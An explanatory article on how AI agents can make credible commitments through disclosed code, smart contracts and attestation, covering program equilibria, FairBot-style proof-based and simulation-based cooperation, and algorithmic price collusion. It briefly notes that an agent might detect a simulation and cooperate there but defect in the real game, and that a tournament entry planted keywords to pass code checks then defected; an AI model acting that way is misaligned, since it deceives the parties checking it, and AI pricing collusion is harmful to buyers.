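# Governing AI agents that bind themselves through verifiable code

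## What it means for an AI agent to bind itself through code

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks for somebody else with little step-by-step direction. It might compare flights on several websites and book one. The person or company it acts for is its deployer. Agents of different deployers have begun to deal with each other directly, and they face an old problem in which both parties could gain from a deal, but each has a reason to cheat and knows that the other does too.

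Software offers some unusual ways to make a promise easier to believe. An agent is a program, so its deployer can let the other side read its code, whereas nobody can inspect a human trader's intentions. The deployer can also deposit money with a second program that pays it out by fixed rules, or use a computer chip to certify which software is running. These methods raise a question for law and policy because rivals who want to keep prices up also need promises they can believe.

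### Commitments and bare promises

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as a step that binds an actor to a course of action, so that backing out later is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the actor will keep it. Commitment and credibility can exist separately. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically, then keeps it secret. The machine firmly commits the Soviet Union to retaliate, but it can't deter an attack because other countries don't know about it.

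A bare promise has the opposite defect: everyone hears it and it binds no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two poachers. One drives an antelope towards the other, who waits with a gun and a truck and has promised to share the money. Once the animal is on the truck, the shooter does best to drive away and keep everything, and the partner can hardly complain to the police. Both can see this coming, so there is no hunt. Now suppose the partner first fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. The shooter has to wait for him, the promise becomes believable, and the hunt goes ahead. The shooter is glad of the alarm, since without it he would have earned nothing. (The antelope would see it differently, which turns out to matter.)

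The alarm works because it changes the incentives when the chance to cheat arrives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives a less friendly case. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone doesn't prove this, but suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or not sell to him. The buyer is using commitment to pressure the seller, not to build trust as the poachers did. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" because it makes threats as well as promises more credible.

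### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for deals that both sides want and neither can trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, usually get credit for discovering it. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two arrested robbers to confess against the other.

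Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so they both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

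The exact payoffs matter less than their order. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a lone defector does best, followed by players who both cooperate, then players who both defect, and finally a lone cooperator.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1. Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

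### Courts, reputation and deposits

People do make deals of this kind all the time, often because a court changes the payoffs. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. If a court makes a lone defector repay the 3 that the partner lost (the difference between 2 and −1), the defector ends up with 0 instead of 3 and would have done better to cooperate. This works only if the court can find the defector, the defector has money to pay, and the court is willing to enforce the deal. Schelling's examples of bargains that fail for want of a binding promise include price agreements that the law will not uphold.

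Reputation can sustain cooperation without a court if the parties expect to meet again. Suppose that once a player defects, the other never cooperates again. Defecting brings 3 now and nothing afterwards, while cooperating brings 2 in every round. If p is the chance of another round after each one, steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 when p is above one third. Even a fairly modest chance of future business can therefore be enough to keep the players cooperating. Reputation is not enough if they meet only once, or if a round offers an unusually large gain from defecting.

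Reputation can discourage cheating even when the same two traders never meet again, provided that later partners hear about it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to model the merchants of medieval Europe, whose trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries ran largely through the fairs of Champagne. A merchant could sell shoddy goods, leave before anyone noticed and never come back. In their account, private judges with little power to punish kept reputation working by passing on word of who had cheated. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this history in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, finding that public institutions enforced contracts there, which makes the fairs weak evidence that traders can police themselves without a state.

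Both remedies are harder to apply to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that a deployer can run an agent remotely and create or delete it in a moment. An agent that disappears after one deal and returns under a new name is like the merchant who left town.

The remaining remedy is a deposit, which older writers call a hostage. It can work even between strangers who will never meet again. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) analyses a one-sided version of the dilemma, in which one party decides whether to trust the other, and only the other can cheat. The party who could cheat may first put up something of value, which they lose if they cheat. The deposit binds if it is worth more than the gain from cheating, which is 3 − 2 = 1 with the payoffs above.

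In the full Prisoner's Dilemma both players can cheat, so both must pay in. Say that each puts up 1.5 and forfeits it by defecting:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, getting 2 rather than 1.5 if the other cooperates and −1 rather than −1.5 if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium, and since both players kept their promises, neither loses a deposit.

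Deposits have two problems. If only A puts one up, A will cooperate and B will defect and collect 3, so A will only want to be bound if B is bound too. A third party also has to hold the money and decide who defected, and that party might be slow, expensive, dishonest or unavailable to two strangers in different countries. Much of the interest in using code to make commitments comes from the hope of doing without a third party.

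### The same table, read twice

The argument so far applies whatever the players are cooperating on. Suppose that A and B are firms whose systems run on a shared network. Each can pay 4 for a safety measure that protects the whole network and is worth 3 to each firm. If both pay, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one pays, that firm gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the other gets 3. If neither pays, both get 0. These are the payoffs in the first table, and almost anyone would want both firms to pay (the top left cell), including people who depend on the network but are not players. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, imagine a larger case in which agents that run AI companies commit not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the others also hold back.

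Now suppose that A and B are the only two sellers of some product, and that the payoffs are profits above what they would earn under ordinary competition. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. If both keep the price high, each makes an extra 2. If only one undercuts, it takes most of the customers and makes an extra 3, while the other is left with unsold stock and loses 1. If both undercut, they are competing as usual and neither makes anything extra. The table is the same as before, but the extra 4 in the top left cell now comes from the buyers, and some people who would have bought at the lower price go without, so the public is better off when the two sellers don't trust each other.

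A deposit of 1.5 each would keep A and B to the safety measure, but it would keep them to the high price equally well. The governance problem is that a device that only helps A and B reach the top left cell cannot distinguish the two cases, because the table leaves out the people who make them different (network users in one, buyers in the other). Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents may come at the expense of those outside the group.

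In competition law, an agreement is the concerted conduct between firms that an enforcer must show for price coordination to be illegal as a conspiracy. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement. Facilitating practices, such as announcing price rises well in advance, fall between the two because they make coordination easier without being price-fixing agreements themselves. Sellers who fix prices have always had trouble binding each other because no court will help them do it. A commitment that executes automatically would remove that difficulty.

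### Three ways to bind an agent

One way an AI agent can make a commitment verifiable is to show the other side its program. For ordinary software this means the source code, the instructions a programmer can read. Most current AI agents also depend on a neural network, whose behaviour is determined by its weights, a very large collection of numbers acquired in training. If B's agent can read A's, then A's agent can make its cooperation conditional on what B's program would do, and B can check that the condition is there. Game theorists study this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then picks an action. They call a Nash equilibrium of such a game a program equilibrium. How much this helps depends on transparency, meaning how much one agent can learn about another's program before acting. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar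 AI scenarios* observes that early writers on AI safety often pictured advanced systems as elegant enough to read each other, whereas systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque as brains. An agent that receives another's weights may therefore still not understand them.

An agent can also bind itself by locking assets in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules when stated conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can secretly rewrite it. Agent A can write a contract that will transfer a sum to agent B under certain conditions, and B can verify the terms before relying on them. Smart contracts are well suited to holding the deposits described in section 1.5. However, Chan and colleagues explain that many deals depend on facts about the physical world, and a smart contract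 is no use for those deals without a reliable digital source for the facts.

Legal usage is broader. The EU's Data Act, as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Smart contract* entry, covers any "computer program used for the automated execution of an agreement or part thereof", with no mention of a blockchain. The Act also requires vendors of smart contracts for sharing data to build in a safe way to interrupt or end a transaction, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *smart contract* page. This requirement is a sensible protection against bugs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a promise that nobody can stop.

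The last way is to prove which software is running, since a deployer could show one program and run another. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware saying which software it is running. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes a scheme in which one machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and the party dealing with the machine uses the result to decide whether to trust it. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse to deal with a system that fails the check. Even a perfect attestation only identifies the program, and someone still has to work out what that program will do.

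These methods can work together, for instance when an attestation supports a deployer's disclosure of its source code. They also share a limit, because binding an agent does not always bind its deployer, who may be able to switch the agent off before it does what it was built to do. Money already in a smart contract, however, is harder to take back.

Views on how to govern agents that bind themselves through code fall into four groups. Some people welcome the new power to commit because it lets agents cooperate where people could not trust each other. Others would restrict it because it helps cartels and extortionists just as much. A third group thinks existing law is enough, since an agent is a tool and its deployer is already responsible for what it does. A fourth wants new institutions for agents, such as registries or a separate legal status. They disagree over four questions: whether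 disclosed code binds anyone, how real AI agents behave when they can read each other's code, whether reading a rival's code amounts to an illegal agreement, and whether auditors can tell harmful agreements from useful ones when their internal workings may look the same.

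## The case for commitment: programs that read each other can cooperate

People who welcome AI agents' new ability to commit start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each get 0 when they could each have had 2. Courts, reputation and deposits can all make cooperation possible, but they depend on a judge, future business or someone to hold the money. Programs that can read each other may need none of these. Two strangers who will meet only once can use such programs to cooperate, and either would lose by trying to cheat.

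Caspar Oesterheld, who studies programs that read each other's code at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that lets an AI system decide how much to donate to other charities (AXRP podcast, episode 49, 2026). The charity could publish the system's code so that the others can see how it will respond to them. He doesn't expect everyone to do this. Disclosure makes sense when both sides stand to gain from a deal. Trading firms also leave decisions to algorithms, but one trader's gain is mostly another's loss, so they have good reason to keep their code secret.

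The results below assume that each side runs the program it shows the other. Whether real agents can meet that condition is a separate question.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. The payoffs are those in the usual table. Programs may use random numbers, so a player can submit one that cooperates 60% of the time. A program that never finishes would leave the outcome undefined, so theorists either forbid such programs or treat them as defecting.

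P(Q) is the move that program P makes after reading program Q. If player A submits P and player B submits Q, their moves are P(Q) and Q(P). The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. The name comes from Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

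The simplest program to exploit this has one rule: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one's, and defect otherwise. Several people have found it independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. (The program has to contain a description of its own text, which sounds impossible but is a standard programming trick.)

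Suppose A and B both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so A's program defects. B then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than the 2 it would get by keeping the original. The same is true for A, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

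The payoffs have not changed, but B is no longer tempted to defect. B can only switch to defecting by submitting a different program, and A's program would read it and defect in response, so B cannot reach the outcome that pays 3.

People sometimes get a similar effect by hiring an agent with a known character. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of whom may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative settlement, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer only makes the other side's lawyer aggressive as well. The arrangement depends on lawyers recognising each other's type, which people do imperfectly, but programs that can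 read each other's text have more information to judge by.

### What programs can sustain

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a much broader result. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that identifies all the payoffs that some equilibrium can support. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the theorem is that programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, and no others. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by each choosing a move, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else set out to hurt them.

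The proof extends the equality check. Each player submits a program containing an agreed plan and a punishment. The program follows the plan if the two texts match and otherwise carries out the punishment, which holds the deviator down to the payoff they could have secured anyway. Nobody gains by deviating as long as the plan gives everyone at least that much.

In the running game this payoff is 0, because a player can always defect and the other player can always defect back. Say that A cooperates with probability a and B with probability b. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, as all four cells of the table confirm. A therefore expects 3b − a, and B expects 3a − b. Programs can sustain any combination in which neither figure is negative. Some examples:

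| A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| 60% of the time | always | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| a third of the time | always | 2.67 | 0 |
| never | never | 0 | 0 |

Programs cannot sustain an outcome in which B always cooperates and A never does, since B would get −1 and could do better by defecting.

Game theorists already had a folk theorem, with much the same two conditions, for games that patient players repeat indefinitely. When players disclose their programs, the result also holds for games they play only once. This matters for AI agents because reputation does little to constrain an agent that may not exist after one deal.

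Kalai and colleagues go further. In their example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. If both enter, each earns 1. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If neither enters, both earn 0. The firms would like to take turns, but they play only once. If they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can get is an average of 2 7/9 each, which they reach when each enters with probability 5/9. Tennenholtz's theorem covers no higher equal payoff.

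Kalai and colleagues use a joint lottery to give each firm an expected payoff of 5. Each firm's commitment device names the agreed plan and submits a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below one half, the first firm enters; otherwise the second does. Neither firm can bias the lottery, because the result is random as long as either number is. The devices have to be binding because the losing firm would prefer to enter too and earn 1. A firm that names a different plan faces the punishment.

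This model appeals to people who favour commitment partly because it is voluntary: a player may refuse every device and play the original game. Each player also makes their own commitment, so they don't need to sign a common contract. But the theorem covers only two players with full knowledge of the game, and they still have to name the same plan.

### One changed character

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that a programmer can break the equality check by adding a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. The texts then differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0, even though both wanted to cooperate. An extra space would have the same effect, as would writing "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect".

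Two players who can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text. This is harder for companies that build complicated agents independently, perhaps years apart. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues warn that a world of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

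Looser checks on the text are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament for such programs, held around 2014, in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner included those words in its code but defected anyway.

Later researchers have therefore tried to write programs that respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. Their two main methods are proving something about the other program and running it.

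### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of logic are sound, meaning that they never prove a false statement. If an opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too and the opponent never gets 3. If FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, each player gets 2 and neither can do better by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium.

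Two copies also cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what the programs would do. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

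They were wrong, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take any statement P and any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. This looks like getting something for nothing, since one might expect a system to trust its own proofs whatever P is. But such systems generally cannot prove that their own proofs are reliable, so the condition is hard to meet. A pair of FairBots meets it because of how they work:

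1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose that there is a proof of P. Each program will find that the other provably cooperates, and so will cooperate itself.
3. It follows that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this much.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Step 4 is the key step, and Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem behind it holds. Their outline starts with the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs will cooperate." Anyone who has a proof of this sentence can also prove that the proof exists, by displaying it. Together, the two facts prove that both programs will cooperate, and the programs respond to such a proof by cooperating. So if there is a proof of the sentence, both programs will cooperate. This is the sentence we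 started with, so we have now proved it. A proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch extended the theorem to programs that give up after checking every proof up to a fixed length, and showed that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Trying every possible string would be far too slow, since the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programmers can choose the order of the search, and that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they first checked the proof that two such programs cooperate.

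This is a large improvement on comparing texts, because two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs up to different lengths. To some extent, they can also cooperate if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

Some changes that look harmless do matter, however. One example is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of it defect against each other if they search far enough for a proof, even though cooperating by default sounds more generous than FairBot's rule. The argument is the same as for FairBot with the two moves swapped, because Löb's theorem applies whichever outcome the players prefer. The paper concludes that two organisations that get along mainly because they don't understand each other could stop cooperating once they open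 their books. It suggests that such organisations first change the default, so that each will cooperate once it has evidence that the other will.

They also sketch how this might look for human organisations. Inspectors from each side examine the other's rules, staff and culture, and find that each organisation cooperates whenever it concludes that the other will. The two then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. This gives both organisations the evidence that their own rules require, though the document is not a contract and nobody could sue over it. The argument applies more loosely to organisations than to programs, because nobody can derive an organisation's next move from its culture as they might from a program's code.

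FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally and earns 2, when it could defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a serious fault, and compare it to rewarding a cold virus for not making you sicker. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is less sure that this is wise, because somebody may be using a naive-looking program to test how you treat naive opponents.

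Cooper and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty, which is that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about what a program containing a large neural network will do. A FairBot would then defect, even if the network would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a program that rewards only provable cooperation gives other developers a reason to write code that people can analyse. They leave open whether a population of programs would evolve in that direction. So far, the proof-based approach mainly shows what is possible in principle for agents built on large neural networks.

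### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running its code. The natural rule is to run the other program against this one and copy whatever it does. This works if only one side uses the rule, but if both do, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018) found a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*. With some small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance e of ending the chain by cooperating, and eventually one does. The program at each level above copies that move, so both programs end up cooperating.

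Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The new program goes through a similar sequence in its simulations, so the players only have to play once.

On the running payoffs, the program is in equilibrium with itself when e is at most 2/3. To see why, suppose that A submits it and B submits some other program, which cooperates with A's program with probability p. A's program cooperates for certain with probability e, and copies B's program the rest of the time, so altogether it cooperates with probability

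e + (1 − e)p.

B gets 3 whenever A cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating, so B's expected payoff is

3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

When e is below 2/3, the number multiplying p is positive, so B earns more the more its program cooperates. B's best choice is p = 1, which earns 3e + 2 − 3e = 2. B would get the same by submitting the same program as A, so it has no reason to deviate. When e equals 2/3, B gets 2 whatever its program does. When e is above 2/3, A's program cooperates unconditionally so often that B does best to defect every time, which earns 3e, or more than 2.

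A designer would normally choose a much smaller e, but making it too small has a cost:

| e | Payoff of an opponent who always defects | Program's own payoff against that opponent | Average runs behind each decision when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 100 |

The average number of runs is 1/e. If each run of a large AI model is expensive, ten runs might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a cheat, though it loses only e on average. But it can deal with opponents that nobody knows how to analyse. Cooper and colleagues stress that it is easy to write and doesn't require the other program to be interpretable.

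The derivation requires B's program to cooperate as often in the simulation as in the real game. This is automatic in a program game, because a program receives only its opponent's text and some random numbers, which look the same in both cases. A real agent might notice that it is in a simulation and cooperate there, then defect in the real game.

The two repairs can work together. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld examines what happens when players choose different robust programs. His simplest case, which he explains on the AXRP podcast, pairs the copying program with one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This is easy to prove because the copying program either cooperates straight away or copies its opponent, so it cooperates in both cases if its opponent does. The proof-based program therefore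 finds its proof and cooperates, and the copying program does the same. The programs can cooperate even if their programmers haven't agreed on a method or on the exact code.

### More than two players

Many of the deals that people hope AI agents will make involve more than two parties, and extending the copying program to these deals is harder than it looks. If there are three players, and each program simulates both of the others unless it cooperates straight away, then each simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations may grow faster than the chains end. With e = 0.1, the calculation by Cooper and colleagues implies that the process has at most a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

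A program can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating just one other player, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2, this works if e is at most 1/3. This approach fails when the programs need to know who cheated first. In another example, one player can only punish a cheat by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the third player. If a simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 2 might have cheated first or might be retaliating against player 3, and punishing the wrong one would reward the cheat.

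Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a number from a shared list of random numbers and treat it as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. The program then simulates everyone at each earlier round and responds to the whole history. Since the simulations only go backwards, they must reach the first round and stop. With the shared list, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than they could secure alone.

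Without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot do as well. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If the other two both hire lawyers, they can enforce a split that gives everyone 9, but one lawyer isn't enough, because a pirate who has lost his gold can't pay the fee. The two honest pirates therefore have to react together. If each program draws its own random numbers, one will often detect the cheating in its simulations when the other doesn't. Against the version of Cooper and colleagues' program without shared randomness, a pirate who defects three quarters of the time can expect at least 10.65 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. They also prove that, without shared randomness, no program that learns about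 the others only by simulating them can keep all three pirates honest.

Large groups of agents would therefore need a common source of random numbers that everyone trusts, which is one reason some people want shared infrastructure for agents.

### Private information

The players so far have known everything about the game except each other's choices. In real negotiations, they usually also know things about themselves that they would rather not reveal. Schelling's buyer from the previous section values the house at $20,000. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $12,000. Any price in between would benefit them both, but whoever reveals their limit invites the other to push for a price close to it. If they both bluff, they may fail to agree on a sale that would have made them $8,000 better off in total.

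In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let programs make disclosure conditional as well. The buyer's program could reveal its figure only to a program that will reveal the seller's figure in return and then set the price halfway between them, at $16,000. The seller's program could do the same. Each program can check how the other will use the information before releasing any, so neither side has to go first and hope that the other won't take advantage.

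DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's method to handle "I'll tell you if you'll tell me", which is circular in the same way as "I'll cooperate if you will". Cooper and colleagues describe the construction roughly as follows. The programs share a random draw, and with a small probability every program carries out its part of the deal immediately. Otherwise, each program simulates all the others and carries out its part if they do. If one of them deviates, the program punishes that player. The shared draw makes all the simulations stop at the same depth, so the method also works for more than two players. The resulting equilibria are approximate, meaning that a player might gain by deviating, but only a little.

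The model assumes that players can prove what they disclose. A company could perhaps prove its costs or stock levels by giving the other program access to its records, but it is harder to see how a buyer would prove what a house is worth to them.

A player's choice of program can carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe two players looking for a prize in one of three places. Each starts in a different place and can see only whether the prize is there. If both go to the right place, each gets $1. Without communicating, they can expect at most two thirds of a dollar each. But suppose each submits a "stubborn" program if the prize is where they are and a "flexible" one if it isn't. A stubborn program keeps its player in place. A flexible program sends its player to the other player's place if the other program is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. Both players then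 find the prize every time without sending each other a message.

### Which equilibrium will the players reach?

Players who can read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate. If A submits a program that always defects, B can't earn more than 0, and always defecting is as good a reply as any. The same holds in reverse, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts much of the theory into a form that a computer can check, and proves a general version of this result. If moves chosen without randomizing form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the program game.

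Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the program game, but it is much easier to escape than in the ordinary game. In the ordinary game, a player who stops defecting while the other carries on drops from 0 to −1. In the program game, a player who switches to FairBot still earns 0 against a program that always defects, and earns 2 once the other player submits FairBot too. The only downsides of switching first are some extra computing time and losing the chance to exploit an opponent who cooperates unconditionally. The players still need to settle on suitable programs, but they no longer have to overcome a temptation to cheat.

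No program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues observe that for any program you choose, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except yours. They suspect that such opponents would rarely appear without a reason.

The other objection is harder to answer. Being able to make a firm commitment doesn't determine what to commit to. The folk theorem supports equal shares of 2 each, but it also supports the outcome in which A cooperates 60% of the time, B always cooperates, and they get 2.4 and 0.8. If A submits a program that plays this way and defects against anything else, B gets 0.8 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so B does better to accept. But if B has submitted the same demand in B's favour, neither program's condition holds, both programs defect, and both players get nothing.

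Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs turn a game into a problem of coordination or bargaining without showing how to resolve it, and they expect the problem to be worse when three or more players have to divide a prize. Kalai and colleagues concede that their method needs a good deal of coordination before it achieves anything better than mutual punishment. They suggest that players could agree on a default, such as the outcome with the largest total payoff. This works well in the running game, where the largest total is 4 and the players reach it by always cooperating, which gives them equal shares. It would be more controversial in a game where most of the largest total went to one player.

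Programs can also respond to greed less drastically. Oesterheld suggests remaining fairly cooperative towards an opponent who takes too much, while punishing them just enough that they gain nothing by it. His copying program already does something like this. With e = 0.1, it cooperates 64% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 60% of the time. The greedy opponent gets 1.32, instead of the 2 it would get by always cooperating, and the copying program still gets 1.16. An equality check would have left them both with 0.

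In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players whose commitments clash end up with 0, which is what they would have got without any programs. The folk theorem shows that programs can enforce a deal by threatening the worst that one player can do to another, and in other games this may be far worse than the result of ordinary play. If such a threat fails to deter the other player and the program carries it out, both players could end up worse off than if neither had been able to commit.

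## The case for restriction: the same power sustains cartels and threats

The theorems about programs that read each other apply to any game with the right payoffs, including one between two sellers who both want to charge more. People who would restrict commitment through code add that sellers may not even need to read each other's code. A seller that lets an algorithm set its prices has already made a kind of commitment, because the algorithm follows its rule until somebody changes it, and rivals can often work out the rule by watching the prices.

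A firm has little reason to cut its price if it expects rivals' pricing algorithms to match the cut within minutes. These algorithms once looked good for buyers because, according to *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), they seemed to promise near-perfect competition online by letting a firm answer a rival's price cut in real time.

### A promise to follow

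*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models two firms whose customers arrive at random. Each firm picks an algorithm that sets its price based on past prices, and keeps that algorithm until it gets a chance to revise it, which also comes at random. In the meantime, its rival can find out what the algorithm is.

An example with only two days shows why this matters. The daily profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which ordinary competition pays each firm 1:

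| | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 high** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1 low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm 1 uses tit for tat, so it charges the low price on day 1 and on day 2 copies firm 2's price from day 1. Firm 2 knows this when it sets its price. Let m be the chance that firm 1 can change its algorithm overnight.

If firm 2 charges the low price on day 1, it earns 1. On day 2 it earns 1 if firm 1's algorithm is unchanged, and at most 3 if firm 1 has revised it. Its expected total is therefore at most

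1 + (1 − m) × 1 + m × 3 = 2 + 2m.

If firm 2 charges the high price on day 1, it earns nothing that day. But firm 1's algorithm will then charge the high price on day 2, unless firm 1 has revised it, and firm 2 can undercut it. This is worth at least

0 + (1 − m) × 3 + m × 1 = 3 − 2m.

The high price is better for firm 2 whenever m is below one quarter. If m is 0.1, the high price brings at least 2.8 and the low price at most 2.2. Firm 2 therefore raises its price first, without being asked. Firm 1 would prefer to keep its own price low on day 2, but it probably won't get the chance, so firm 2 can rely on it.

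In the full model, Salcedo shows that if customers arrive often enough and firms revise their algorithms rarely enough, the firms' joint profits come very close to a monopolist's once both have had a chance to revise. This holds with near certainty in every equilibrium. The proof uses an algorithm that charges a high price until the rival undercuts it, then never charges that price again. A rival that sees this algorithm and expects it to stay in place for long does best to cooperate.

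This claim is stronger than the folk theorem in the previous section because competition does not survive in Salcedo's model, whereas the folk theorem allows programs to sustain either high prices or competition.

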